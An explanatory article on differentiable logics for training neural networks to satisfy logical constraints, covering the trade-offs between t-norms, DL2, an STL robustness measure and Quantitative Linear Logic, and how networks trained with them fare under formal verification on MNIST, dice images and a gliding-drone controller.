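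With other t-norms, a pass is reliable when the formula only joins outputs with "and" or a "for all" built from the same t-norm. Every t-norm lies at or below the minimum, so a degree above 0.5 means that every part is above 0.5. "Every image labelled as a stop sign is red and octagonal" has this form if the labels select which images the "for all" covers. A fail is not reliable, because a formula can fail even when every part is above 0.5, as with the batch of 100 images at 0.99.

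An "or" or an "if ... then" needs a higher pass mark, and in some logics no pass mark works. When the crisp stop-sign rule is false on an image, its Reichenbach degree is always below 0.75, so a pass mark of 0.75 excludes false passes but also fails many images that obey the rule. The safe pass mark depends on the formula, since an "or" of three false parts can reach almost 0.875 under the product. Under Łukasiewicz, three false parts can already reach 1, so no pass mark can exclude false passes.

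The meaning of a score of 0.8 therefore depends on the logic, the wording of the rule and the batch size, so a designer can use the score to compare networks only if all three stay the same. To check the crisp rule on a batch, it is simpler to round the outputs and evaluate the rule in classical logic. Rounding removes the gradient, but the designer needs the gradient only during training.

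## Which logical laws must a trainable logic give up?

With minimum as "and", rounding a formula's truth degree gives the same verdict as classical logic, but training corrects only one of the two parts. The product corrects both parts, but it can fail a formula whose parts both pass. Some of this conflict is unavoidable, because certain laws of classical "and" are incompatible with the slopes that training needs. Four properties matter here, with f(x, y) standing for the score of "x and y":

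- **Soundness:** if the logic scores a formula as true, the formula is true in classical logic, and likewise for false.
- **Idempotence:** f(x, x) = x, so stating a requirement twice changes nothing.
- **Associativity:** f(f(x, y), z) = f(x, f(y, z)), so the placing of brackets doesn't matter.
- **Shadow-lifting:** improving either part always improves the whole.

The last of these names comes from Varnai and Dimarogonas (2020), *On Robustness Metrics for Learning STL Tasks*. They wanted to stop one part of an "and" from hiding progress in another. Their formal definition is weaker than the name suggests, because it requires a positive slope in every part only where all parts have the same nonzero score.

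### The impossibility theorem

No differentiable "and" is idempotent, associative and shadow-lifting. To prove this, take any score x at which shadow-lifting requires positive slopes.

1. Associativity and idempotence give f(x, f(x, y)) = f(f(x, x), y) = f(x, y).
2. Differentiate both ends with respect to y, at y = x. If s is the slope of f in its second part at (x, x), the chain rule gives s × s = s, so s is 0 or 1. Shadow-lifting rules out 0, so s = 1.
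3. The same argument for f(f(y, x), x) = f(y, x) gives a slope of 1 in the first part.
4. By idempotence, raising both parts from x by a small amount raises the score by that same amount, so the two slopes must add up to 1. But 1 + 1 = 2.

Varnai and Dimarogonas present this as a remark with an example, though later papers call it a no-go theorem. They compare the scores 1, 1 and 1 + ε with the scores 1, 1 + ε and 1 + ε. Associativity and idempotence let us merge repeated scores, so both lists reduce to 1 and 1 + ε and must give the same result. But shadow-lifting requires the second list to give a higher result, so no conjunction can have all three properties.

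The remark mentions only associativity and shadow-lifting because the paper has already assumed idempotence. Without idempotence the remark is false, since multiplication of truth degrees is associative and has a slope of 0.7 in each argument at (0.7, 0.7).

The result also fails without differentiability. The minimum is idempotent and associative, but the proof does not apply to it because it is not differentiable where its two inputs are equal.

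Varnai and Dimarogonas also prove that no "and" can be sound, idempotent and smooth everywhere if positive scores mean "satisfied" and negative scores mean "violated". If one part scores 0 and the other is positive, the "and" is on the boundary between satisfied and violated, so it must score 0. It still scores 0 as the positive part shrinks towards 0, so its slope with respect to that part is 0 at (0, 0). By symmetry, both slopes are 0 there, but idempotence requires them to add up to 1.

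### What each logic gives up

The table includes two logics designed with these properties in mind: Varnai and Dimarogonas's measure for signal temporal logic (STL), and Quantitative Linear Logic, which Flinkow and colleagues tested in May 2026. The other entries follow *Taming Differentiable Logics with Coq Formalisation* (Affeldt, Bruni and colleagues, 2024).

| "And" in | Idempotent | Associative | Shadow-lifting |
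|---|---|---|---|
| Gödel | yes | yes | no |
| Łukasiewicz | no | yes | no |
| Yager | no | yes | no |
| Product | no | yes | yes |
| DL2 | no | yes | yes |
| STL measure | yes | no | where the parts are equal |
| Quantitative Linear Logic | no | yes | yes |

The theorem allows a logic to keep two of the three properties, but the Łukasiewicz and Yager (p = 2) logics keep only associativity because of their flat regions.

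Without idempotence, overlapping requirements can give the same violation extra weight by accident.

### The STL measure

Signal temporal logic describes behaviour over time, such as "the robot visits both regions at least once every four seconds". Its traditional score is a margin, positive when the behaviour satisfies the formula and negative when it doesn't. "Not" flips the sign, "and" and "always" take the minimum, and "or" and "eventually" take the maximum. Varnai and Dimarogonas wanted to use this score as a reward for a robot that learns by trial and error, but the minimum increases only when the lowest-scoring part of the formula improves.

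They replaced it with a weighted average. Let m be the lowest score, and let rᵢ = (ρᵢ − m)/m be the relative distance of the score ρᵢ from it. The "and" of all the scores is then

- Σ ρᵢ × exp(−ν × rᵢ) / Σ exp(−ν × rᵢ), if m is positive
- Σ m × exp(rᵢ) × exp(ν × rᵢ) / Σ exp(ν × rᵢ), if m is negative
- 0, if m is 0

The measure approaches the minimum as the positive parameter ν grows. In the running example, with a cut-off of 0.5, "red" has a margin of 0.2 and "octagonal" a margin of 0.1. At ν = 3, their weights are about 0.05 and 1, so "red and octagonal" scores 0.105.

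If all n scores are equal, the average is that same score, and each part has slope 1/n. But the average is not associative. With the scores 1, 1 and 2, "(1 and 1) and 2" gives 1.047, "1 and (1 and 2)" gives 1.022, and combining all three at once gives 1.024. A specification therefore has to state how its parts are grouped.

Improving one part can even lower the measure's score, a flaw its inventors acknowledge. In the table, ν = 3 and one part stays at −1 while the other rises.

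| Other part | −1 | −0.63 | 0 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score of the "and" | −1 | −0.923 | −0.970 | −0.998 |

A robot that raises the second part from −0.63 to 1 has satisfied a requirement it was violating, and its reward falls.

Varnai and Dimarogonas show that this behaviour follows from their other demands. One is scale invariance: multiplying every score by K multiplies the result by K. The score of "−1 and K" is therefore K times the score of "−1/K and 1". When K is large, the failing part −1/K is close to 0, where the other demands make the score of the "and" follow the failing part with slope 1. The score of "−1 and K" is then about K × (−1/K) = −1. So as K grows, the score starts at −1, rises because of shadow-lifting, and must then fall back towards −1.

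The measure therefore meets the 2020 definition of shadow-lifting, but improving one part doesn't always raise the overall value. Flinkow and colleagues describe shadow-lifting as requiring the overall value to rise whenever any part does. They still say the STL measure is shadow-lifting, which is true only under the weaker 2020 definition.

Varnai and Dimarogonas tested their measure in a simulation where a robot had to keep visiting two nearby regions, and ran each set-up 25 times. The robot satisfied the task 20–25% sooner with their measure than with the minimum. But when it had no guidance towards the right route, it found a feasible one in only 60% of runs with their measure, compared with 84% with the minimum. Even weak guidance raised both rates to 100%. This single small task shows that shadow-lifting can speed up learning, but not that it usually does.

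### Which scores prove something?

Affeldt and colleagues define soundness so that it applies to every logic. A formula with the logic's score for "true" must be true in classical logic, and a formula with its score for "false" must be false. For fuzzy logics, these scores are 1 and 0.

Łukasiewicz and Yager (with p = 2) fail this test. With the comparison operators that Ślusarz and colleagues added, "5 ≤ 3" has degree 0.75. The Łukasiewicz degree of "5 ≤ 3 or 5 ≤ 3" is then min(0.75 + 0.75, 1) = 1, and the Yager degree is also 1, although the statement is false. The product gives 0.9375 and Gödel gives 0.75, and both logics are sound. This kind of soundness doesn't restrict the degrees between 0 and 1, so the product can be sound even though it fails to agree with rounding.

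DL2's loss is 0 if and only if the constraint holds. Fischer and colleagues proved this first for single comparisons, then for constraints built from them. DL2 represents "and" by adding losses, and the sum is 0 only if every loss is 0, since none can be negative. It represents "or" by multiplying losses, and the product is 0 only if at least one of them is 0.

Capucci and colleagues object that the loss never reaches 0 in practice, and that the theorem doesn't explain why lowering the loss should bring a network closer to satisfying the constraint. The loss can reach 0 for a single input, as the example image with cut-offs of 0.5 shows. But the loss reported during training is an average over a whole batch, often at the worst points an attack can find, and a single violation keeps that average above 0. The theorem then shows only that there is at least one violation, whether the average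 is 0.5 or 0.01.

In STL, negation is the obstacle to soundness. "3 = 3" has score 0, which has to count as true. Its negation has score −0, which is also 0, so it counts as true too. Affeldt and colleagues considered counting only infinite scores as true or false, but no formula built from comparisons reaches them, so the theorem wouldn't apply to any such formula. Removing 0 from the range would leave a point where the score isn't differentiable. They therefore proved soundness only for formulas without "not". Varnai and Dimarogonas had already argued that their "and" is sound, and the new proof covers whole formulas built with "and" and "or".

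### A common language and machine-checked proofs

Comparing these logics was awkward because each had its own language and range of scores. The Logic of Differentiable Logics, by Ślusarz and colleagues, gives them a single language. It has both quantifiers and types for real numbers, fixed-length vectors, positions in a vector, and functions. Some of the interpretation, such as how to look up an entry in a vector, is the same for every logic, but the range of scores, the connectives and the comparisons depend on the logic. A user can write "if no pixel changes by more than ε, no output changes by more than δ" once, and it becomes a different loss under each logic.

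Affeldt and colleagues rebuilt this language in the proof assistant Coq, since renamed Rocq, but left out the quantifiers. Their proofs therefore concern formulas about one input at a time. The work uncovered several mistakes in earlier proofs on paper:

- Some of the same researchers had tried to prove Yager sound by analogy with the other fuzzy logics. The analogy fails because Yager includes Łukasiewicz as a special case.
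- They had assumed that the fuzzy comparison operators always return a degree between 0 and 1. Coq required a proof, and the operators needed correcting.
- The published proof of shadow-lifting for STL covered only one of two cases. The complete proof needs L'Hôpital's rule, which they had to add to Coq's library.

The 2020 paper works out the case with a negative minimum and leaves the positive one to the reader, but Affeldt and colleagues say the negative case was the missing one. Their printed formal definition also requires positive slopes only where the common score is positive, whereas the original covers negative scores too. The conclusion still holds because the calculation for STL works for either sign. But a proof assistant checks only that a proof establishes the statement someone typed in, so people still have to check that it is the statement they meant.

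In the extended version, *A Foundation for Differentiable Logics using Dependent Type Theory*, Affeldt, Bruni and colleagues (2026) examine which logics fit the residuated lattice, a structure logicians have long used for fuzzy logic. A residuated lattice has two kinds of "and". One is the minimum, or its equivalent, and the other can be any t-norm with a matching implication, which means that "a and b" is at most c exactly when b is at most "if a then c". This divides the conflicting laws between two connectives, so the minimum can supply idempotence and the t-norm can supply the slopes.

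All four fuzzy families have the lattice structure, and so does DL2 once it is given a minimum, a maximum and an implication. The STL measure doesn't, because its "and" isn't associative. Its limit as ν grows does have the structure, but that limit is the minimum, which is not shadow-lifting. Affeldt and colleagues also wrote proof rules for DL2 and for the limiting version of STL, and showed them to be sound. They conclude that only the product and DL2 combine the lattice structure, shadow-lifting and sound proof rules.

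### Quantitative Linear Logic

Linear logic, which Jean-Yves Girard introduced in 1987, also distinguishes two kinds of "and". It treats statements as resources that a proof cannot freely copy or discard, so "A and A" can differ from "A". This makes it a natural basis for logics that give up idempotence. Quantitative Linear Logic follows the same pattern and scores formulas with real numbers. A lower score means a truer formula, from −∞ for completely true to +∞ for completely false, and a formula counts as satisfied if it scores 0 or below.

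The comparison "x ≤ y" has score x − y, and "not" flips the sign. One "and" adds the scores. The other, which specifications normally use, is a smooth version of the maximum:

soft "and": (1/p) × log(exp(p × a) + exp(p × b))

soft "or": −(1/p) × log(exp(−p × a) + exp(−p × b))

The number p is called the hardness. As p grows, the soft "and" approaches the larger of the two scores, which is the worse violation, and the soft "or" approaches the smaller. Flinkow and colleagues chose these operations because machine learning already uses them. Cross-entropy losses combine by addition, so a logical loss built from such sums and logarithms can be added to them without rescaling.

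The classifier from earlier gives the correct class a score of 2.0 and its rivals 2.3 and 1.5. The requirement that neither rival scores higher than the correct class has two parts, with scores 2.3 − 2.0 = 0.3 and 1.5 − 2.0 = −0.5. At p = 5, the exponentials are exp(1.5) ≈ 4.482 and exp(−2.5) ≈ 0.082. Their sum is 4.564, its logarithm is 1.518, and dividing by 5 gives 0.304. The slope in each part is that part's share of the sum, here 0.98 and 0.02. Training mostly pushes down the leading rival, but it also pushes the other one further below the correct class. With DL2, the slopes would be 1 and 0.

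These slopes are positive everywhere, so the soft "and" is shadow-lifting in the strong sense. They can still be too small to matter. With scores of 3 and −1, the slope in the second part is about 0.000000002.

The soft "and" is also associative, because combining three parts gives (1/p) times the logarithm of the sum of all three exponentials, wherever the brackets go. By the impossibility theorem, it can't be idempotent, and "a and a" has score a + log(2)/p rather than a.

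That constant is also the largest error the soft "and" can make with two parts. Let m be the larger of the scores a and b. The sum of the two exponentials is at least exp(p × m) and at most twice that. Taking logarithms and dividing by p gives

m ≤ soft "and" ≤ m + log(2)/p

At p = 5, the error is at most 0.139. For n parts the limit is log(n)/p, which is 0.92 for a hundred parts.

The soft "and" errs only on the safe side. Its score is never below the worst violation, so a score of 0 or less proves that every part holds. The score can be positive even when both parts narrowly hold, since −0.1 and −0.1 give 0.039. The soft "or" is more dangerous because it can count a violated formula as satisfied. Its score can be up to log(2)/p below that of the better option, so two options that both fail by 0.1 give 0.1 − 0.139 = −0.039.

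A larger p makes these errors smaller but brings the gradients closer to those of the maximum. At p = 50, the error is at most 0.014, but the slope for the rival with a score of 1.5 is about 4 × 10⁻¹⁸. Flinkow and colleagues' soundness theorem holds only in the limit, where the connectives are the exact maximum and minimum, so it doesn't cover training, which uses a finite p.

With cut-offs of 0.5 in the stop-sign rule, the example image gives "stop < 0.5" a score of 0.4, "red ≥ 0.5" a score of −0.2 and "octagonal ≥ 0.5" a score of −0.1. At p = 5, the soft "and" of the last two is −0.005. The whole rule, written with "or", has a score of −0.030, so it is satisfied, as in classical logic. Unlike DL2, this logic still provides a gradient, with slopes of −0.33 for the network's "red" output, −0.55 for "octagonal" and 0.12 for "stop".

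Quantitative Linear Logic also has its own implication, which subtracts the score of the condition from the score of the conclusion. It gives a different result here. The condition "stop ≥ 0.5" has score −0.4, so the implication has score −0.005 + 0.4 = 0.395 and the image violates the rule. This implication holds only if the conclusion is at least as true as the condition, and it has the same meaning in the soundness theorem. A user who wants the classical "if A then B" has to write "not A, or B".

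### Giving every loss value a meaning

In the companion paper, Capucci and colleagues aim to interpret every value of the loss, which DL2's theorem doesn't do. They assign each proof a number, called its validity, which is calculated arithmetically from the proof's starting assumptions. The provability of a formula is the highest validity that its proofs can reach or approach.

For instance, "if A or A, then A" has a proof with two branches, one for each A. Both branches have validity 1, and at p = 1 the rule for "or" combines them into 1/(1/1 + 1/1) = 1/2. The loss of the same statement is log 2, and exp(−log 2) is also 1/2, so the missing idempotence lowers the proof's validity and raises the loss by equivalent amounts.

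The adequacy theorem says that this match is general. For a given network, labelled example and input,

exp(−loss of the formula) = provability of the formula

where the network's outputs and the label serve as the assumptions. The classifier's loss of 0.304 corresponds to a provability of 0.74, a loss of 0 to 1, and a loss of −0.5 to 1.65. Any reduction in the loss therefore makes the formula more provable. (Readers who compare the two papers should watch the notation, because one formula in the companion paper swaps the symbols for soft "and" and soft "or".)

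This connects the loss to a system of proof, but not to the crisp property. Capucci and colleagues derive a yes-or-no version, in which a formula is satisfied if its provability is above 0. Every finite loss meets that standard, including the loss of the classifier that picks the wrong class. The useful threshold for a safety requirement is a loss of 0, and the soft "or" still produces false successes at that threshold.

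The theorem also covers only propositional formulas, which use connectives to combine statements about a single input. It allows a "for all" over a finite list, which is equivalent to a long "and", but not "for every image within ε of this one", which ranges over infinitely many inputs. An attack has to pick one of those inputs, and the theorem then applies only to the loss at that input. Capucci and colleagues hope to add quantifiers that work as integrals over a range of inputs. For now, only experiments support the claim that lower losses lead to more verified networks. Flinkow and colleagues acknowledge that they have no proven bound linking a trained network's loss to the crisp property.

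## How often does a network trained on a logical loss pass formal verification?

The share of test images for which verifiers have proved the trained property has ranged from none to almost all across experiments. It depends on the choice of logic, the property, the size of the region around each image and the attack used to find violations during training.

### Why a low loss can coexist with a violation

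In DL2, a loss of 0 guarantees that the constraint is satisfied, but training rarely reaches 0. An average loss above 0 doesn't show how many examples violate the constraint. An average of 0.001 over 100 images could come from one image with a loss of 0.1 or from 100 images with a loss of 0.001 each.

The logical loss also competes with accuracy. Suppose the correct output in the training data is 1, but a rule says that the output y must not exceed 0.8. With squared error as the prediction loss and DL2's penalty for the rule, the total loss is

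(y − 1)² + λ × max(y − 0.8, 0)

At λ = 0.2, this loss is smallest at y = 0.9, so even a perfectly trained network violates the rule. The output meets the rule only if λ is at least 0.4, and then it is further from the data. In *A General Framework for Property-Driven Machine Learning*, Flinkow and colleagues trained a controller for a gliding drone on several rules. Its typical error rose from about 0.0004 to between 0.0007 and 0.0022, in an output range only 0.012 wide.

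Another reason is that training evaluates the loss only at the points it tries. In their first tests of Vehicle's losses, Ślusarz and colleagues chose these points at random. A PGD attack searches harder, but it still returns a point inside the region, and the loss at that point can't exceed the largest loss in the region:

loss at the attacked point ≤ largest loss in the region ≤ upper bound from a verifier

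More steps and restarts can help an attack find a larger violation, but the result is still only a lower bound on the worst violation. Training reduces this lower bound, while the worst violation may stay high. Flinkow, Pearlmutter and Monahan, in *Towards Correct-by-Construction Machine-Learnt Models*, point out that minimising a lower bound on the worst case gives no guarantee.

Finally, the verifier may check a different formula from the one used in training, a mismatch that Vehicle is meant to prevent. Sometimes a tool's limitations make the change necessary. For example, in their first verification experiment, Flinkow and colleagues had to replace a rule about probabilities with one about raw scores because Marabou could not handle softmax, the function that turns a classifier's raw scores into probabilities.

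### Constraint security and verified satisfaction

Two measures show how large the gap is. They go back to Casadio, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Network Robustness as a Verification Property*, and later studies apply them to other constraints as well. For a constraint that must hold everywhere within ε of each test input:

- **Constraint security** is the share of test inputs around which an attack finds no violation.
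- **Verified satisfaction** is the share of test inputs around which a verifier proves that no violation exists.

On the same set of inputs, the share for which the constraint actually holds lies between these two numbers. It also can't exceed the verified share plus the share on which the verifier ran out of time. Both measures cover only the neighbourhoods of test inputs, so even a verified satisfaction of 100% leaves the rest of the input space unchecked.

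Some studies also report constraint accuracy, which tests a random point near each input instead of one chosen by an attack. This measure is far too lenient. In one MNIST experiment from 2026, ordinary classifiers gave the correct digit the highest score at 94% of random nearby points, but for every test image, an attack could find a nearby point where they did not.

Verifiers run out of time because the number of cases to check can grow exponentially. Most of the networks in these experiments use ReLU neurons, which pass on positive sums unchanged and replace negative ones with 0. If a neuron's sum has the same sign throughout the region, the verifier can treat the neuron as a linear function. Each neuron whose sign is undecided can double the number of cases, so 30 of them give up to 2³⁰, or about a billion. Good bounds eliminate many cases at once, but larger regions leave more neurons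 undecided. The problem is NP-hard, and no known method is fast on every network.

### A test on 500 digits

In *Comparing differentiable logics for learning with logical constraints*, Flinkow and colleagues trained three small classifiers on MNIST: one on the labels alone, one with DL2 and one with the fuzzy comparison operator. The property required the correct class to keep a raw score of at least 3 when every pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1, changes by up to 0.4. This is a single comparison without connectives, so every t-norm gives the same loss.

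Marabou then checked the property in regions of several sizes around each of 500 test images, with a limit of 30 seconds per image. Each cell in the table gives the numbers of images for which Marabou proved the property, found a violation and timed out.

| ε | Labels only | DL2 | Fuzzy comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 195 / 196 / 109 | 495 / 1 / 4 | 498 / 1 / 1 |
| 0.2 | 3 / 441 / 56 | 384 / 29 / 87 | 368 / 29 / 103 |
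| 0.3 | 0 / 500 / 0 | 183 / 148 / 169 | 157 / 144 / 199 |
| 0.4 | 0 / 500 / 0 | 73 / 283 / 144 | 27 / 266 / 207 |

At ε = 0.2, training with a logical loss raised the number of proofs from 3 to 384 with one logic and 368 with the other. At ε = 0.4, the size used in training, both of these networks had a constraint security of 100% because the attack found no violations, but Marabou found violations around more than half of the images.

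Flinkow and colleagues mention poor attack settings as one possible cause. Another possible cause is that both losses are flat wherever the correct class scores above 3, so an attack that starts there has no gradient to follow.

The published percentages exclude images on which the verifier timed out. At ε = 0.4, those percentages are 20.5% for the DL2 network and 9.2% for the fuzzy-logic network. The verifier proved the property for 14.6% and 5.4% of all 500 images, respectively. If the property also holds for every image that timed out, the true shares are 43.4% and 46.8%. The experiment therefore doesn't settle which network satisfies the property more often at this ε.

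Timeouts are most common when a network comes close to satisfying the property, so better training can make verification slower. At ε = 0.3 and 0.4, the verifier never timed out on the network trained on labels alone, because violations were easy to find.

The property is also weaker than it looks, because it sets a minimum for one raw score and ignores the other nine. A network can satisfy it by raising all ten scores together, which doesn't change its choice of digit. Flinkow and colleagues say this is why even the network trained on labels alone had a constraint security of 79.7%. Comparing the correct class with the other classes would be more meaningful, but would take more queries per image.

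### A controller for a gliding drone

Kessler, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2025) went beyond images in *Neural Network Verification for Gliding Drone Control*, which studies a controller for a centimetre-sized glider modelled on a winged seed. The network receives six numbers that describe the glider's position and motion and outputs how far to shift the centre of mass. The glider should follow the line y = −x. The networks learned by imitating a conventional controller. The study compares four training methods: ordinary training, adversarial training that penalises abrupt changes in the output, and training with losses based on DL2 and on Gödel logic.

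One rule requires the network to tip the glider's nose down when the glider is at least a distance y* above the line, and another requires it to tip the nose up when the glider is at least y* below. A smaller y* makes each rule stricter, because the rule then covers positions closer to the line. Kessler and colleagues looked for the smallest y* at which Marabou could prove each rule for all inputs within the range of the training data.

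| | Ordinary | Adversarial | DL2 | Gödel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Far above the line: nose down | 46 | 30 | 30 | 27 |
| Far below the line: nose up | 42 | 42 | 42 | 42 |

Training with DL2 and Gödel logic used y* = 2, so the proved rules start to apply only 13 to 21 times as far from the line. The horizontal positions in the data span only about 41 units. Kessler and colleagues conclude that the guaranteed region is too wide to be useful in real applications.

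Flinkow and colleagues had reported much better results for constraint security when they trained the controller, with 98.4% for the first rule under either logic, compared with 34.4% for ordinary training. But they had trained and attacked the controller on boxes around individual data points, whereas the rule that Marabou checked has a sloping boundary and covers the whole input range. The disappointing thresholds may therefore come from the change of formula as well as from violations that the attacks missed.

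A third rule, which required a moderate output near the line, failed at every y*. A fourth, about a fast glider just above the line, held for every network at every y*. This result is suspicious because in the training study an ordinary network broke the corresponding rule at every random point tested. Kessler and colleagues say that the desired behaviour does not occur in the training data, and their queries cover only inputs within the range of that data. The rule may have held because no input in that range met its condition.

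Another property limits how much the output can change near each training point. With ε = 0.001 and an allowed change of 0.01, Marabou proved it for 17.0% of points after ordinary training and 23.9% after adversarial training. However, the printed specification compares the network's output with the output recorded in the training data, not with the network's own output at the original point. If the experiments used that version, the results partly measure accuracy. That would explain why widening the region a hundredfold, with the allowed change fixed at 0.1, lowered the adversarially trained network's share only from 99.7% to 92.5%.

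Marabou analyses the network without the glider's physics, so Kessler and colleagues used CORA, which computes a region guaranteed to contain every possible flight path. The adversarially trained network passed the test of keeping the glider within 2 units of the line after 20 seconds, but the ordinary one did not. The test covered a range of starting heights with every other starting condition fixed, and some calculations took more than eight hours. Kessler and colleagues note that the difference may come partly from how well each network had learned to imitate the original controller.

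### The comparison of May 2026

*Quantitative Linear Logic for Neuro-Symbolic Learning and Verification* contains a much broader test. In it, Flinkow and colleagues compare Quantitative Linear Logic (QLL), which some of them invented, with DL2, the STL measure and four fuzzy logics. They use MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and a set of 340 photographs of dice, and test four main properties:

- **Fixed score:** the correct class's raw score stays above a fixed threshold.
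- **Correct class on top:** no other class scores higher than the correct one.
- **Clothing or footwear:** for an item of clothing, the correct class scores at least as high as every class of footwear, and vice versa.
- **Exactly one:** for each pair of opposite faces of a die, the network reports exactly one as visible.

The appendix adds "not both", an easier version of the dice rule that only forbids reporting two opposite faces together.

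Each set-up ran with five random seeds. The software adjusted λ during training so that the gradient from the logical loss was half the size of that from the prediction loss, and nobody tuned the settings for individual logics. Marabou then checked a random selection of test images, with a limit of 30 seconds per check. The table gives average verified satisfaction for the region size used in training, with QLL's hardness p and the corresponding STL parameter ν both set to 5. A dash marks a combination missing from the published results.

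| | Labels only | DL2 | Fuzzy logics | STL | QLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed score, MNIST | 2.0% | 24.2% | – | 93.4% | 93.4% |
| Fixed score, Fashion-MNIST | 0% | 15.2% | – | 99.0% | 99.0% |
| Correct class on top, MNIST | 0% | 10.4% | 0% | 0% | 46.0% |
| Correct class on top, Fashion-MNIST | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 23.2% |
| Clothing or footwear | 19.0% | 31.0% | – | 25.8% | 87.2% |
| Exactly one, dice | 6.2% | 3.2% | 2.9–5.9% | 10.6% | 14.7% |
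| Not both, dice | 12.4% | 13.5% | 11.8–12.9% | 73.5% | 69.7% |

QLL leads or ties in every row except the last. Training with it lowers accuracy only slightly. On MNIST, training for "correct class on top" reduced accuracy from 97.6% to 96.1%. When Marabou checked the same networks on regions half as wide, it proved the property for 88.2% of images with the QLL network, 38.6% with DL2, 1.4% with STL and none with the fuzzy logics.

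Results vary widely between seeds. For "correct class on top" on MNIST, QLL averages 46.0% with a standard deviation of 23.2 points, and DL2 averages 10.4% with a standard deviation of 21.6 points. DL2's figures imply that one of its five networks reached about 49%, slightly above QLL's average, while the other four were close to 0%.

The dice test set has only 68 photographs, so QLL's 14.7% for "exactly one" corresponds to about 10 photographs, compared with about 4 for the networks trained on labels alone. With standard deviations of 10.3 and 6.2 points, this is weak evidence of a difference.

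### When each logic attacks itself

The paper's main table measures constraint security with an attack that uses the same loss as the training. A flat loss can then hide violations twice, first during training and again during testing. The appendix repeats the attack on every network with a QLL loss. These are the results for "correct class on top" on MNIST:

| | Security, own attack | Security, QLL attack | Verified | Timed out |
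|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | – | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Gödel | 94.7% | 0.3% | 0% | 0.4% |
| Łukasiewicz | 92.3% | 0.2% | 0% | 0.2% |
| Product | 94.3% | 0.3% | 0% | 0.5% |
| Yager, p = 2 | 93.3% | 0.2% | 0% | 0.2% |
| DL2 | 70.4% | 23.1% | 10.4% | 26.4% |
| STL | 68.5% | 8.2% | 0% | 4.0% |
| QLL | 67.7% | 67.8% | 46.0% | 30.0% |

The fuzzy logics reach a security of more than 92% almost entirely because the attack is weak. When the correct class already scores highest, every fuzzy comparison in the rule has degree 1 and zero gradient, so the attack makes no progress. The QLL loss still has a nonzero gradient there, which leads towards images on which a rival class scores better.

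Flinkow and colleagues write that the gap between security and verification is consistently smaller after training with QLL. If every network faces the QLL attack, the gap for this property is 22 points for QLL, 13 for DL2 and less than 1 for the fuzzy logics, so the claim no longer holds. The fuzzy logics have a small gap because both their security and verification rates are close to zero. QLL's advantage here is that its networks resist a stronger attack and pass verification more often. Verification timeouts don't explain its advantage over DL2, because the QLL attack found violations around 77% of test images for DL2, so the share that satisfies the property can't be much above 23%.

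The choice of loss probably also harmed the training of the fuzzy networks. Their own flat losses also guided the attack during training, so the attack found few violations for them to learn from. Their accuracy of 97.5% to 97.6% and their lack of resistance to the QLL attack are almost identical to those of the networks trained on labels alone. In the "not both" experiment, the Gödel and Łukasiewicz networks match the label-only networks exactly in average accuracy, verified share, timeouts and standard deviations, most likely because the logical loss never changed them.

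The 0% for fuzzy logics therefore reflects the whole set-up, including the comparison operator and the attack. It doesn't show that t-norms are bad at combining constraints. Training the fuzzy networks on violations found with a QLL attack would be one way to test whether they are.

Flinkow and colleagues interpret the poor results of the fuzzy logics as evidence that shadow-lifting matters. But the product "and" also has this property, and networks trained with it did no better than those trained with the other fuzzy logics.

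### The range of values and the operators

The "fixed score" property has no connectives, so it isolates the effect of the range of values. QLL and STL both use the threshold minus the correct class's score as the loss, so their results agree to the last digit and don't independently confirm that both logics work. DL2 uses the same difference but replaces negative values with 0. That change lowered verified satisfaction from 93.4% to 24.2% on MNIST, and from 99.0% to 15.2% on Fashion-MNIST.

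A loss that can go below 0 always gives the attack a gradient to follow. It also lets training keep widening the margin after the network meets the threshold, which makes a proof easier. The experiment doesn't separate these two benefits. As in the earlier digit test, a network can pass by raising all its scores together, so a classifier with a verified satisfaction of 99.0% could still change its answer easily.

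The operators matter as well. STL and QLL have the same range and the same comparisons, but they differ by 61 points on "clothing or footwear" and by 46 on "correct class on top" for MNIST. Both properties join several comparisons with "and". The first has three or five, depending on the image, and the second has one for each rival class. STL's weighted average may handle these badly, since improving one part can lower the score of the whole. Flinkow and colleagues find that the gradients of STL's operator deviate more from those of the exact maximum than QLL's do. The difference almost disappears on "not both", where STL reaches 82.4% and QLL 82.9% with the best setting for each logic.

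The setting also explains why the paper gives two figures for QLL on "clothing or footwear". The 97.4% in its introduction is for hardness p = 1, and the 87.2% in its main table is for p = 5. The appendix has two more values:

| Hardness p | Accuracy | Verified | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84.4% | 97.4% ± 2.5 | 2.0% |
| 2 | 84.9% | 90.4% ± 12.6 | 8.2% |
| 5 | 85.2% | 87.2% ± 12.3 | 12.0% |
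| 10 | 85.3% | 88.0% ± 11.4 | 10.4% |

A lower p spreads the gradient more evenly over the rival classes, which may help keep all their scores low. But with standard deviations of 11 to 13 points in three of the QLL rows, five seeds are too few to show that p = 1 is better. Timeouts could also account for most of the difference, since the verified and timed-out shares add up to more than 98% in every QLL row. Every QLL row has a far higher verified share than DL2, whose share would still be below 68% if every timeout counted as a proof.

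All of these networks are tiny by current standards. The image classifiers in the 2026 comparison have two convolutional layers, with 4 and 8 channels, followed by two ordinary layers. Flinkow and colleagues, who describe the experiments as purely demonstrative, kept them small so that verification would be feasible. Verification still took almost nine days of computing, compared with less than four for training.

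## What can turn a low loss into a guarantee?

A verifier's proof is a guarantee however the network was trained, but in experiments so far, attempts at a proof have often failed. An engineer can then retrain on any counterexamples the verifier finds, train on the kind of bounds that verifiers compute, or change the output layer so that the network can't break the rule.

### Train, verify and train again

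Flinkow and colleagues describe the usual cycle of checking the property, retraining if the check fails, and checking again with the same formula. Vehicle suits this cycle because it derives both the loss and the verifier's queries from one specification.

Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2023), in *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks*, analyse a version that keeps a growing list of counterexamples:

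1. Find the weights that do best on the original task while satisfying the property at every input on the list.
2. Ask a verifier for the input that violates the property most.
3. If no input violates it, stop. Otherwise, add the input to the list and go back to step 1.

The training loop can stop only when the verifier proves that the network satisfies the constraint. An attack that finds no counterexample isn't enough. If the verifier times out, it provides neither a proof nor a new counterexample to train on.

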